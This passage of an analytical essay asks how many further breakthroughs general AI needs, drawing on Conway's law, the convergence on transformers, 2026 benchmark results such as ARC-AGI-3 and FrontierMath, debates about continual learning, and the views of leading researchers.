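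The results were very different for open collaborative projects, most of which produce free software. Researchers found a clear match in five of 18 studies, a partial match in three and none in ten, though Colfer and Baldwin consider one of the ten flawed. People in these projects often work together intensively for a short time and then move on, and the core programmers contribute to many parts of the program. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let contributors coordinate without the fixed ties that a firm relies on.

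One direct comparison seems to contradict this. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared open-source programs with similar ones written by close-knit teams, mostly inside companies. They calculated the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. The share was lower for the open-source program in all six comparisons. For financial software, it was 7.7%, compared with 47.1% for the commercial program.

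Scattered volunteers therefore seem to write programs whose parts depend less on one another. But that doesn't show that a more complicated organisation produces work with more content. The two financial programs have almost the same number of files, 466 and 471, because the researchers paired programs of similar size. Nielsen's argument depends on a field's social structure indicating how much theory it has, and this study measured only how tightly a program's parts depend on one another.

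Machine-learning research in 2015 also resembled open projects more than firms. Researchers published their methods, often shared their code, and changed collaborators from one paper to the next. The evidence for Conway's law is weakest in such settings.

### From engineering to discovery

Nielsen accepts that Conway's law doesn't apply directly to AI, because nobody yet knows what the parts are. He compares this to designing a Boeing 747 without knowing about jet engines. Conway went further and held that a theory is a system "in the same sense" as an aircraft. His example was an air-crash investigation, in which the explanation of the accident contains smaller explanations of the flight path, the radio messages and the damage.

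Crash investigators can divide the work this way because they know beforehand what kinds of question to ask. Mirroring seems to depend on such knowledge. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* describes 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms. When the design was stable, the firms and their suppliers shared less information about loosely connected components, as the hypothesis predicts. Colfer and Baldwin describe ten cases in which firms divided up a product before they understood how its parts depended on one another, and all ten performed poorly. When researchers don't know what the parts of a mind are, staying in one undivided field may be sensible, and needn't mean that they have little theory.

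### Ideas, people and money

Medicine fits Nielsen's pattern only partly. Immunology formed around a discovery, as he says. But he also lists epidemiology among the subfields that grew out of deep insights such as the germ theory, and epidemiology is older than that theory. London had an Epidemiological Society by 1850, and John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854, decades before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Other specialities have little to do with any one idea. Paediatrics and geriatrics are defined by the patient's age, emergency medicine by urgency, and radiology by its instruments.

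A deep idea can reduce the number of subjects in a field. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell added to the theory of physics and merged three subjects into one by showing that electricity, magnetism and light all follow from one set of equations.

Nielsen defines a deep idea as one that founds a field, so counting fields is not an independent way to check how many deep ideas there are. The count also lags behind discoveries. When Nielsen was writing, attention was about a year old and had no field of its own, so his measure would have missed the idea that has mattered most since.

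The best evidence that knowledge itself leads people to specialise comes from patents. Jones (2008) reasoned in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that inventors must learn what others already know before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they have to study longer or specialise more narrowly. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a US patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch technical fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade.

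To measure how much knowledge lay behind a patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Where that total was large, teams were bigger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. This supports Nielsen's claim that specialisation follows knowledge, at least for inventors. But most patents contain no deep idea, so thousands of small improvements could force people to specialise just as a few great discoveries could.

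Specialities can also multiply because a field has more people. In Jones's model, inventors avoid crowded areas because those who duplicate one another's work earn less, so a growing population of inventors should spread across more areas even if it discovers nothing fundamental. Conway noticed that managers are encouraged to expand their organisations because their prestige depends on the size of their budgets, and that an organisation, once it exists, will find something to design.

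Nielsen thought the biggest breakthrough in machine learning might be that research becomes profitable, which would pay for large teams and create new markets. He was right about the money, which makes his measure harder to use because any growth in specialities since 2015 reflects investment as well as ideas.

### Deep learning after 2015

The field has grown. NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, received 1,838 papers in 2015 and 21,575 in 2025, nearly 12 times as many. Robot learning got its own conference in 2017, the engineering of machine-learning systems in 2018, and language models in 2024. People now make careers of interpretability (working out what a trained network computes internally) and alignment (making systems pursue the aims people intend).

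Some of these specialities have ideas of their own. Interpretability researchers, for example, study how a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern spread over many units. Systems engineers have found ways to compute attention without repeatedly moving large tables of numbers in and out of slow memory. By Nielsen's measure, deep learning is therefore deeper than it was.

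It is less clear how many of the new specialities should count. Nielsen points out that the design of the 747 doesn't reflect Boeing's accountants, and he restricts Conway's law to the people who do the designing. Most interpretability research examines models that already exist, so much of it might not count under that rule. Alignment would count, because learning from human feedback came partly from alignment researchers and is now a standard part of training.

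Growth in the number of papers is a poor measure of growth in ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and reported in 2021 that, as a field grows, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, which makes them harder for new work to displace. Joel Klinger and colleagues analysed AI research preprints and reported in 2020 that the diversity of their topics had stopped growing in recent years. They also reported that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Their data end before the boom in chatbots, which could have increased or reduced that diversity.

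### One design for many kinds of data

While the number of researchers and specialities grew, the networks they used became more alike. In 2015, specialists in images and translation would have used quite different designs. Many in both fields now use transformers, because transformers accept almost anything that can be split into a sequence of tokens.

| Data | Common approach in 2015 | A later transformer | One token or position |
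|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Long short-term memory networks | GPT (2018) | A word or piece of a word |
| Images | Convolutional networks | Vision Transformer (2020) | A patch of 16 by 16 pixels |
| Speech | Long short-term memory and convolutional networks | Whisper (2022) | 20 milliseconds of sound |
| Proteins | Statistics of related sequences | ESM-2 (2022) | One amino acid, a link in the chain |

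The convergence isn't complete. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 protein system, uses attention but adds components for reasoning about distances in space. For example, if one part of a protein is close to a second, and the second to a third, the first and third can't be far apart. Many image generators use a transformer but learn by removing noise from pictures instead of predicting the next token. Some recent language models replace part of their attention with methods that need less computation.

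Even so, a researcher who understands transformers and gradient descent can follow much of the work on all four kinds of data. This resembles Maxwell's unification of electricity and magnetism more than it resembles specialisation in medicine. A general method absorbed what separate groups had built for each kind of data, so the field may have gained an important idea while losing some of its divisions, and Nielsen's measure would count only the lost divisions.

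Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, sees the convergence as a danger. In January 2026 he said of Silicon Valley, "They're all digging the same trench" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Kahn reports that LeCun also called the industry dangerously monolithic, and Nielsen had used the word "monolithic" for deep learning in 2015. LeCun has a commercial interest here, because his new company is developing an alternative to language models. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he also uses the trench image in his pitch that Europe can still catch up.

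The mirroring studies partly support his worry. Colfer and Baldwin describe a "trap" in which firms organised around today's design fail to see a better one coming from outside. The best-known case is the makers of the equipment that prints circuits on chips. MacCormack and colleagues recount that market leadership changed hands with each new generation of these machines. AI companies that build their teams around language models could be in the same position. Nielsen noticed a similar problem among academics, who he said tend to focus on whatever is in fashion.

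A crowded field could overlook a missing idea, but that doesn't show that an idea is missing. We would expect researchers to concentrate on one approach if they were all following a fashion, but also if they had all found the right one.

### Would the measure have predicted the progress since 2015?

In 2015, Nielsen's measure, social complexity, would have shown older research on language as having far more theory than deep learning. The older field had separate groups working on grammar, word senses, translation, summaries and dialogue, with their own methods and test collections. But the measure would have favoured the approach that performed worse, since transformers trained to predict text went on to do most of these jobs better than the specialised programs.

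The conference on language models began two years after ChatGPT came out and seven years after the transformer, and interpretability grew quickly once there were capable models to study. These specialities formed around abilities that already existed, so counting specialities in advance could not have predicted those abilities. The social structure of deep learning in 2015 gave no sign that systems would pass the bar exam and write code. Even LeCun, who thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, said at Davos that current systems can do both.

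Nielsen did better in the same chapter when he reasoned from what would be useful. He predicted that thousands of companies would build products that work out what users mean instead of taking their words literally, and that a few of these products would profoundly change how people deal with computers.

He was also partly right that separate disciplines would matter. Today's chatbots and reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which was already a separate field, and on engineers who can keep thousands of processors working on one training run. But these systems needed only a few disciplines, not the "complex and surprising structure" that he expected general AI to require.

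His claim was about general AI, so progress that falls short of it can't refute him. Continual learning would be a fairer test. If it comes only after a new speciality has developed its own deep ideas, his pattern will have held in an important case. If existing teams add it to transformers with ordinary engineering, the measure will have failed again.

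## What the strongest systems of 2026 can and cannot do

People who think AI lacks an important idea usually point to something current systems can't do. That makes the claim testable, because if a later system does it with methods that already existed, no idea was missing. Three recent tests each target a particular weakness, and the best score on each rose from 5% or less to more than 60% within a year and a half.

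### Puzzles and research mathematics

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system picks up new skills rather than how much it has memorised. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot beside it. People can solve these puzzles without training, but the best models scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its new model on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

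The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also holds a yearly competition. When the 2025 winner scored only 24%, ARC Prize wrote on its website that "new ideas" were "still needed". A year later, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Fields Model, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winning system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

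One candidate for those new ideas is the refinement loop, in which a program proposes an answer, checks it against the examples, and revises it. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A summary of that analysis, *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), ranks reasoning systems built this way alongside the invention of the transformer. Proposing and checking is one of the oldest procedures in AI, and the change was probably that models had become good enough to propose useful revisions. Whether that is a new idea depends on how finely one distinguishes ideas.

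Epoch AI's FrontierMath is meant to test whether language models can solve mathematics problems without recalling similar ones. Its problems are unpublished, and their answers are hard to guess but can be checked by computer. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the early problems, expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder, research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

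These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The old version may have marked some right answers wrong, but errors on that scale can't explain most of the rise. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only repeat mathematics they have seen. It doesn't show that they can choose problems worth solving, since people wrote every question.

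### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests systems on small video games without telling them the rules or the goal. A system has to explore, work out both, and plan its actions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so trying everything blindly earns a low score.

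In March the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation then studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the summer, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that could refute a conjecture in mathematics. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions and 99.9% under different ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

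The conditions differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It passes each picture of the game to the model, sends back the chosen action, and determines how much of the past the model can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

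OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning, and it used compaction instead of deleting old messages. In compaction, the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this scale.

| Model and date of result | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
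|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | no figure reported |

The December figures come from Faisal. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored at full effort in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, because the two models used different harnesses.

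ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is part of intelligence. But people play with their memories intact, so the provider's set-up is closer to the human test. It adds saved reasoning and summaries, which hardly amount to a deep idea. The provider's set-up also can't account for most of the progress, since the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months.

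The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is general AI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is the ability to learn a skill from little experience. People have long seemed far better at it than machines, and ARC Prize had expected it to still separate people from machines on ARC-AGI-3. It thought that even a model that solved a game might need many more actions than a person.

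The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this partly by inventing a compact notation for each game. One plan consisted of three short commands to extend one mechanism to length 3, pull another back to length 2, and shorten the first to length 1.

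This is strong evidence that a trained system can learn a small new world quickly, but much weaker evidence about the learning algorithm that produced the system. Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of other material before its first game. Such pre-training in effect avoids the need to learn new concepts quickly, because if it covers nearly every concept a new problem requires, only their combination is new.

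The comparison also leaves out cost. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 a game, so the same sum would have paid for around 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

One small result suggests that pre-training on text isn't always necessary. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is well above the largest language models' scores in May 2025, though the small model was presumably trained on many similar puzzles.

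### Memory and continual learning

Long-term memory means keeping facts and events for months or years and finding them when they are needed. The nearest recent measurement, GraphWalks, tests a more modest ability: the model receives a long list of links in a network and has to trace paths through it. On inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* notes that these are Google's own figures.

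A million tokens is about 750,000 words, far less than a child hears in a year. GraphWalks therefore measures how well a model uses a long document in front of it, and even there the best systems make mistakes. For anything longer, developers store records outside the model and let it search them. In the winning paper of the 2026 ARC competition, Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history by writing code. This works well for facts, but storing records doesn't make a model more skilled.

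Continual learning adds the ability to improve. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure continual learning. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, but it covers learning only within a single game, and that learning does not change the model's weights.

Today's models store a great deal of knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in their context (the text they can process at once). *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to a person with amnesia, because nothing passes from the context into the weights. To update the weights, developers usually retrain on the old material together with the new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to having to relearn driving from scratch to learn parallel parking.

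The workarounds range from simple note-taking to changing the model's weights. A model can keep a file of notes and read it at the start of each job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write such notes by rewarding notes that help with later tasks and penalizing length, though its author had not yet tried this. The coding company Cursor has updated its model's weights using users' sessions as often as every five hours. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of additional weights for a separate language model, replacing a slow training run.

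### Can an imitator learn to learn?

Steven Byrnes doubts that notes and longer contexts can ever be enough for continual learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) considers a neural network that learns the Atari game Breakout. It plays at random at first and improves over a million rounds because practice changes its weights. Suppose a second network learns to imitate the first at every stage of its training, and the second network's weights are then frozen. To improve with practice as the first did, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity.

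Byrnes thinks this is hopeless because the imitator can copy what the learner did, but not the process that made the learner better. A language model trained on human writing is in much the same position, since it copies the products of people's learning.

Byrnes often illustrates the point with linear algebra. He imagines a language model whose training text contains nothing about linear algebra or anything that depends on it, but which is given several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover or take the subject further, though he says that nobody has run the experiment.

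His reason is that ideas in a textbook build on one another, but a transformer has only as many steps as it has layers in which to make sense of them, however long the book is. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers, and processing starts again at the bottom for each new token. A student may find the same books equally baffling on the first day, but her brain changes as she reads, and after a few weeks she can build on sentences that once meant nothing to her.

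A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that the model can put what it works out in its upper layers into words, which its lower layers can then take as input. Reasoning models already get past the limit on steps in this way. Attention also gives each new token access to stored results from all the earlier ones, and the commenter argues that these can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. The commenter accepts that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient.

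Byrnes answers that if no textbook could teach the model eigenvectors in a single pass, the notes couldn't either, because they are only more textbook material. He adds that even if the student could send her notes back in time to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because she would still have to spend weeks learning.

Byrnes is right that each pass has a fixed number of steps, but his conclusion needs the stronger premise that no text, however well chosen, can make a new concept usable quickly. That premise seems false for shallow concepts, because models routinely work with terms that a user has just defined. Nobody knows whether it is true for a tall stack of concepts, each depending on the last. Astra's private notation on ARC-AGI-3 is only slight evidence against Byrnes, because the notation was new but the concepts of lengths, rotations and patrolling guards were not.

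Another commenter cited an apparent counterexample, an experiment in which an agent trained on another agent's learning history appeared to overtake its teacher. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably seen later and better stages of the teacher's practice than the graph showed, and the commenter conceded the point. A fair test would be to cut off the training data before the teacher had finished learning and check whether the imitator kept improving. This would be inexpensive, and a clear success would seriously weaken Byrnes's case.

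His argument is also narrower than the title may suggest. He accepts that a system that collects its own experience and retrains its weights might be a continual learner, though the learning would then come from the code around the model. Another commenter attributes the limit to the transformer rather than to imitation. If so, a design that carries its internal state forward might avoid the limit.

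If Byrnes is right, general AI needs at least one more idea, a way for a model to turn experience into lasting changes to its weights without damaging what it has already learned. Longer contexts, better notes and more reinforcement learning may be enough if the first commenter is right.

### Original conjectures

Byrnes sees the same limit in mathematics. He says mathematicians seem to agree that language models have not produced useful new conceptual frames, despite their success with proofs. An original conjecture, in this sense, is a new claim or concept that other people find worth pursuing. Proving someone else's conjecture is a different ability, and there is much better evidence that models have it. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians posed decades earlier.

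Faisal reports still larger claims from December 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Specialists would need a long time to check such a proof, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from it yet. Even if the proof holds, it would settle a problem that Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

There is no good measure of AI systems' ability to make original conjectures. Counting conjectures would be useless, because a program can produce thousands of true but boring statements. As with deep ideas, it may take years to see whether a conjecture matters. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap". For now, people choose the problems, models search for proofs, and a computer checks the result where possible.

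### Reliability and physical skill

To complete long tasks reliably, a system must get every step right or detect and fix its mistakes. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot fix its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. If the model always fails the other questions, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5%. Taking a vote across repeated attempts would help a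 great deal in the first case but not at all in the second.

To catch mistakes, developers mostly rely on tests for programs, proof checkers for formal proofs, and human review for the rest. This is ordinary engineering, and it works where mistakes are easy to detect. A research plan with a flaw that nobody notices for six months is a harder case, and it again raises the question of learning from experience.

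The strongest systems are much better at reasoning about the physical world than at physical skill, meaning the ability to act competently with a body in unfamiliar places. Google says Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on a test of physical reasoning, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but the test involves answering questions about a scene, not carrying out a physical task. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 provides better evidence of physical skill. It sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports.

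That is one failure in 25, on a single kind of job in a factory, where engineers can control the lighting, the parts and the layout. They cannot do this in a home. Companies work around robots' shortage of experience by having people steer them through tasks and by training them in simulation. To gain physical skill, robots may need only more data, which is slow and expensive to collect with real machines, or they may need a method that lets them learn much more from each attempt.

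### Why behaviour is ambiguous evidence

An AI system's failure doesn't by itself show what would fix it. The following three failures had different causes, though all looked from the outside like a lack of intelligence. Overcoming the perceptron's limits took a new idea, backpropagation. Image recognition before 2012 mainly lacked data and computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the software around it discarded its reasoning.

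The last case should make forecasters cautious about the present list of gaps. By the end of July 2026, changing two settings had tripled the score on the public games. At the start of that month, it would have been reasonable to say that language models could not learn an unfamiliar game as they played, and that this needed a new idea. Continual learning now looks like a more fundamental problem than a choice of settings, as learning on the fly did then.

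A pass is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained their models for the test. ARC-AGI's files represent the colours in its grids as digits. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* notes that models used the correct colours for those digits without being told them, a sign that their training data included ARC material. Practising on similar puzzles isn't cheating, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that a model can handle new problems. ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden games, which makes training for the test harder, though a company could still build thousands of games in the same style. OpenAI was studying the test closely some weeks before Astra's launch. This doesn't show that it trained Astra on such games, but outsiders can't rule that out.

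Outsiders also cannot tell which ideas went into a commercial model. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not list the methods. Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from scaling, many small improvements or something only OpenAI knows. Astral Codex Ten suggests the laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms "lying around" and would try them if scaling stalled. If so, some of the ideas that seem to be missing may already exist inside companies.

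The open competition partly avoids this secrecy. Its winners had to publish their solutions, so anyone can read how a system worked from a few examples to score 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The methods the winners added were enough for a test that its organisers had said a year earlier required new ideas. Less is public about the open models they started from, because a company can release a model's weights without explaining everything it did to train them.

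## How many further breakthroughs researchers expect

Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the people who build and study AI systems may know better than outsiders what is missing. Their views range from thinking nothing is missing to thinking the whole approach must change.

### The AAAI survey

In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI (AAAI, 2025). This is the figure people quote most often. Two thirds of the respondents were mainly in universities, and about a fifth were students. The report also drew on the views of 24 experienced researchers.

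The 76% may not represent all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the questions on general AI was between those two figures, only about 110 to 200 people gave the sceptical answer.

The wording is a bigger problem. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, while the panel was at work, so one respondent might have counted its training as a current approach and another as something new. "Unlikely" could mean a 40% chance or a 2% chance. Someone who thought one small idea was missing would have given the same answer as someone who thought a hundred were. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* blurred the result further by replacing "current AI approaches"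 with large language models. A researcher could doubt language models and still expect existing work on robots and reinforcement learning to be enough.

The survey also suggests what many respondents thought was missing. 61.8% said that symbolic techniques, such as explicit logic and rules, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That already looks doubtful, because in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, using models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

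The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel's list of gaps includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, and understanding cause and effect. But according to the chapter on embodied AI, researchers may have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance, and there is no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

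In a much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in mid-2024. They asked mainly about risks and benefits, because they think surveys that ask for predictions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. The survey doesn't help to count the missing ideas, so we have to rely on individuals for numbers.

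### No further breakthroughs

In November 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in Cambridge that general AI would need another breakthrough and that pushing language models further would not be enough. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build general AI as people had traditionally understood it. The statements could both be right, since OpenAI released o1 between them and Altman may regard reinforcement learning on checkable results as the breakthrough.

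Dario Amodei of Anthropic is close to the same position. Kahn reports that Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, which leaves little time for a long series of discoveries. Amodei has also said that continual learning may not be a barrier, because training on many tasks and long contexts could substitute for much of it. His prediction covers only several fields, so it could come true before a machine can do the full range of human mental tasks.

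### One or two

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He said that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would probably say more breakthroughs are needed. He also pointed out that what he calls scaling up itself involves innovation, so many smaller ideas may be needed even if no big breakthrough is.

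Hassabis has named eight gaps in current AI systems, which is more than the number of further breakthroughs he expects. He told Kantrowitz that systems need continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of their context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He also said they fall short in physical skill and in the highest forms of creativity. In another talk that week, he added learning from a few examples. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that he added consistency a month later, because models that win medals in mathematics can still fail at elementary problems.

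One or two breakthroughs could close eight gaps only if some of the gaps have the same cause. A model that could update its own weights as it worked, keeping what was important, would have a long-term memory and need less context, and it might stop repeating its mistakes. It's harder to see why it would become more creative. Hassabis thinks part of the answer may already exist in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, but he doesn't know whether its methods will work outside games. If they do, the breakthrough he has in mind will be an old idea made to work in a new setting, like several ideas behind today's language models.

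His forecast for when general AI will arrive has changed much more than his list of what it still needs. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. In January he expected general AI in five to ten years. By October he expected it in two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He may think the breakthroughs are close, or he may have become more confident that scaling will be enough.

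Hassabis also sets an unusually high standard for general AI. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes Hassabis's "Einstein test", in which a system that knows only the science of 1901 has to derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Very few people could pass it. The test is harder than what Einstein did, because his paper on light used measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. A model restricted to texts from before 1901 would have far less to learn from than today's models, so it might fail for lack of data rather than lack of an idea.

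Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks at least one important thing is missing from current AI. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared current models to a student who practises programming for ten thousand hours but may end up a worse programmer than one who practises for a hundred. He said he had ideas about the cause but would not discuss them. He later clarified that he expects scaling to keep producing improvements, but that something important will still be missing.

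### One undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes also expects one central discovery, but he thinks it will replace language models rather than improve them. In "Brain in a box in a basement" (2025), he argues that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, the learning algorithm of the cortex, and that nobody has found it yet. His main evidence is that humans invented language, science and technology over thousands of years without a more advanced species to supply training data, whereas language models learned from what humans had already written.

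Byrnes gives little weight to the absence of a rival to language models. Language models themselves were a minor research topic in 2018, and an approach can look unimpressive until its last important part is in place. He guesses that once a rival system shows any impressive sign of general intelligence, getting it far beyond human ability could take as little as zero to 30 person-years of further research. That estimate leaves out the work needed to reach that point, so it is little help in judging how many ideas are missing today.

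The history of human invention is evidence that a powerful learning method exists, but it doesn't show that the method is simple. Humans also had bodies, innate drives and other people. An engineer might have to recreate some of those conditions before the method could achieve much.

### A handful

In August 2022 the programmer John Carmack, who had recently started an AI company called Keen Technologies, guessed on Lex Fridman's podcast that general AI still needed fewer than six key insights. He thought each would probably fit on the back of an envelope, and that the program would have tens of thousands of lines rather than millions. Like Kurzweil, he reasoned partly from the small size of the genome. He also said that nobody knew what the insights were, so no one can tell whether the methods behind reasoning models include any of them.

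François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at putting together exact, step-by-step procedures for new problems. He proposes a system that searches for small programs and uses a neural network to guide the search. This could count as one idea, combining the two methods, or as two, since program search is an old field in its own right.

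*Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet's textbook, argues in its "Future of AI" chapter that companies hide the gap by fixing individual failures. It reports that more than 25,000 people work full-time supplying language models with better answers, and that a small change to a corrected question can bring the mistake back. These corrections are a good reason to distrust success on familiar puzzles, but they can't explain the more recent results on hidden ARC-AGI puzzles, whose answers the workers could not have supplied in advance.

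### A different approach

Yann LeCun rejects large language models as a route to general AI because, in his view, they lack a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that a system can choose between plans. For example, a tea towel falling off a table could land in many slightly different ways, and a network that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on details nobody could know. LeCun wants networks to predict a more abstract description, in which the towel ends up on the floor.

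Even this single proposal has several parts. LeCun's 2022 design has six modules, including the world model, a short-term memory and a module that measures how bad a situation is. He would still train them with deep learning, so his proposal builds on existing methods.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols. His programme has four main elements: this hybrid design, a large store of prior knowledge, methods for reasoning over that knowledge, and models of the situation that the system keeps up to date. These elements resemble the aims of Cyc, but Marcus wants systems to rely much more on learning.

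| Person | Breakthroughs still needed | What is missing | Role of today's language models |
|---|---|---|---|
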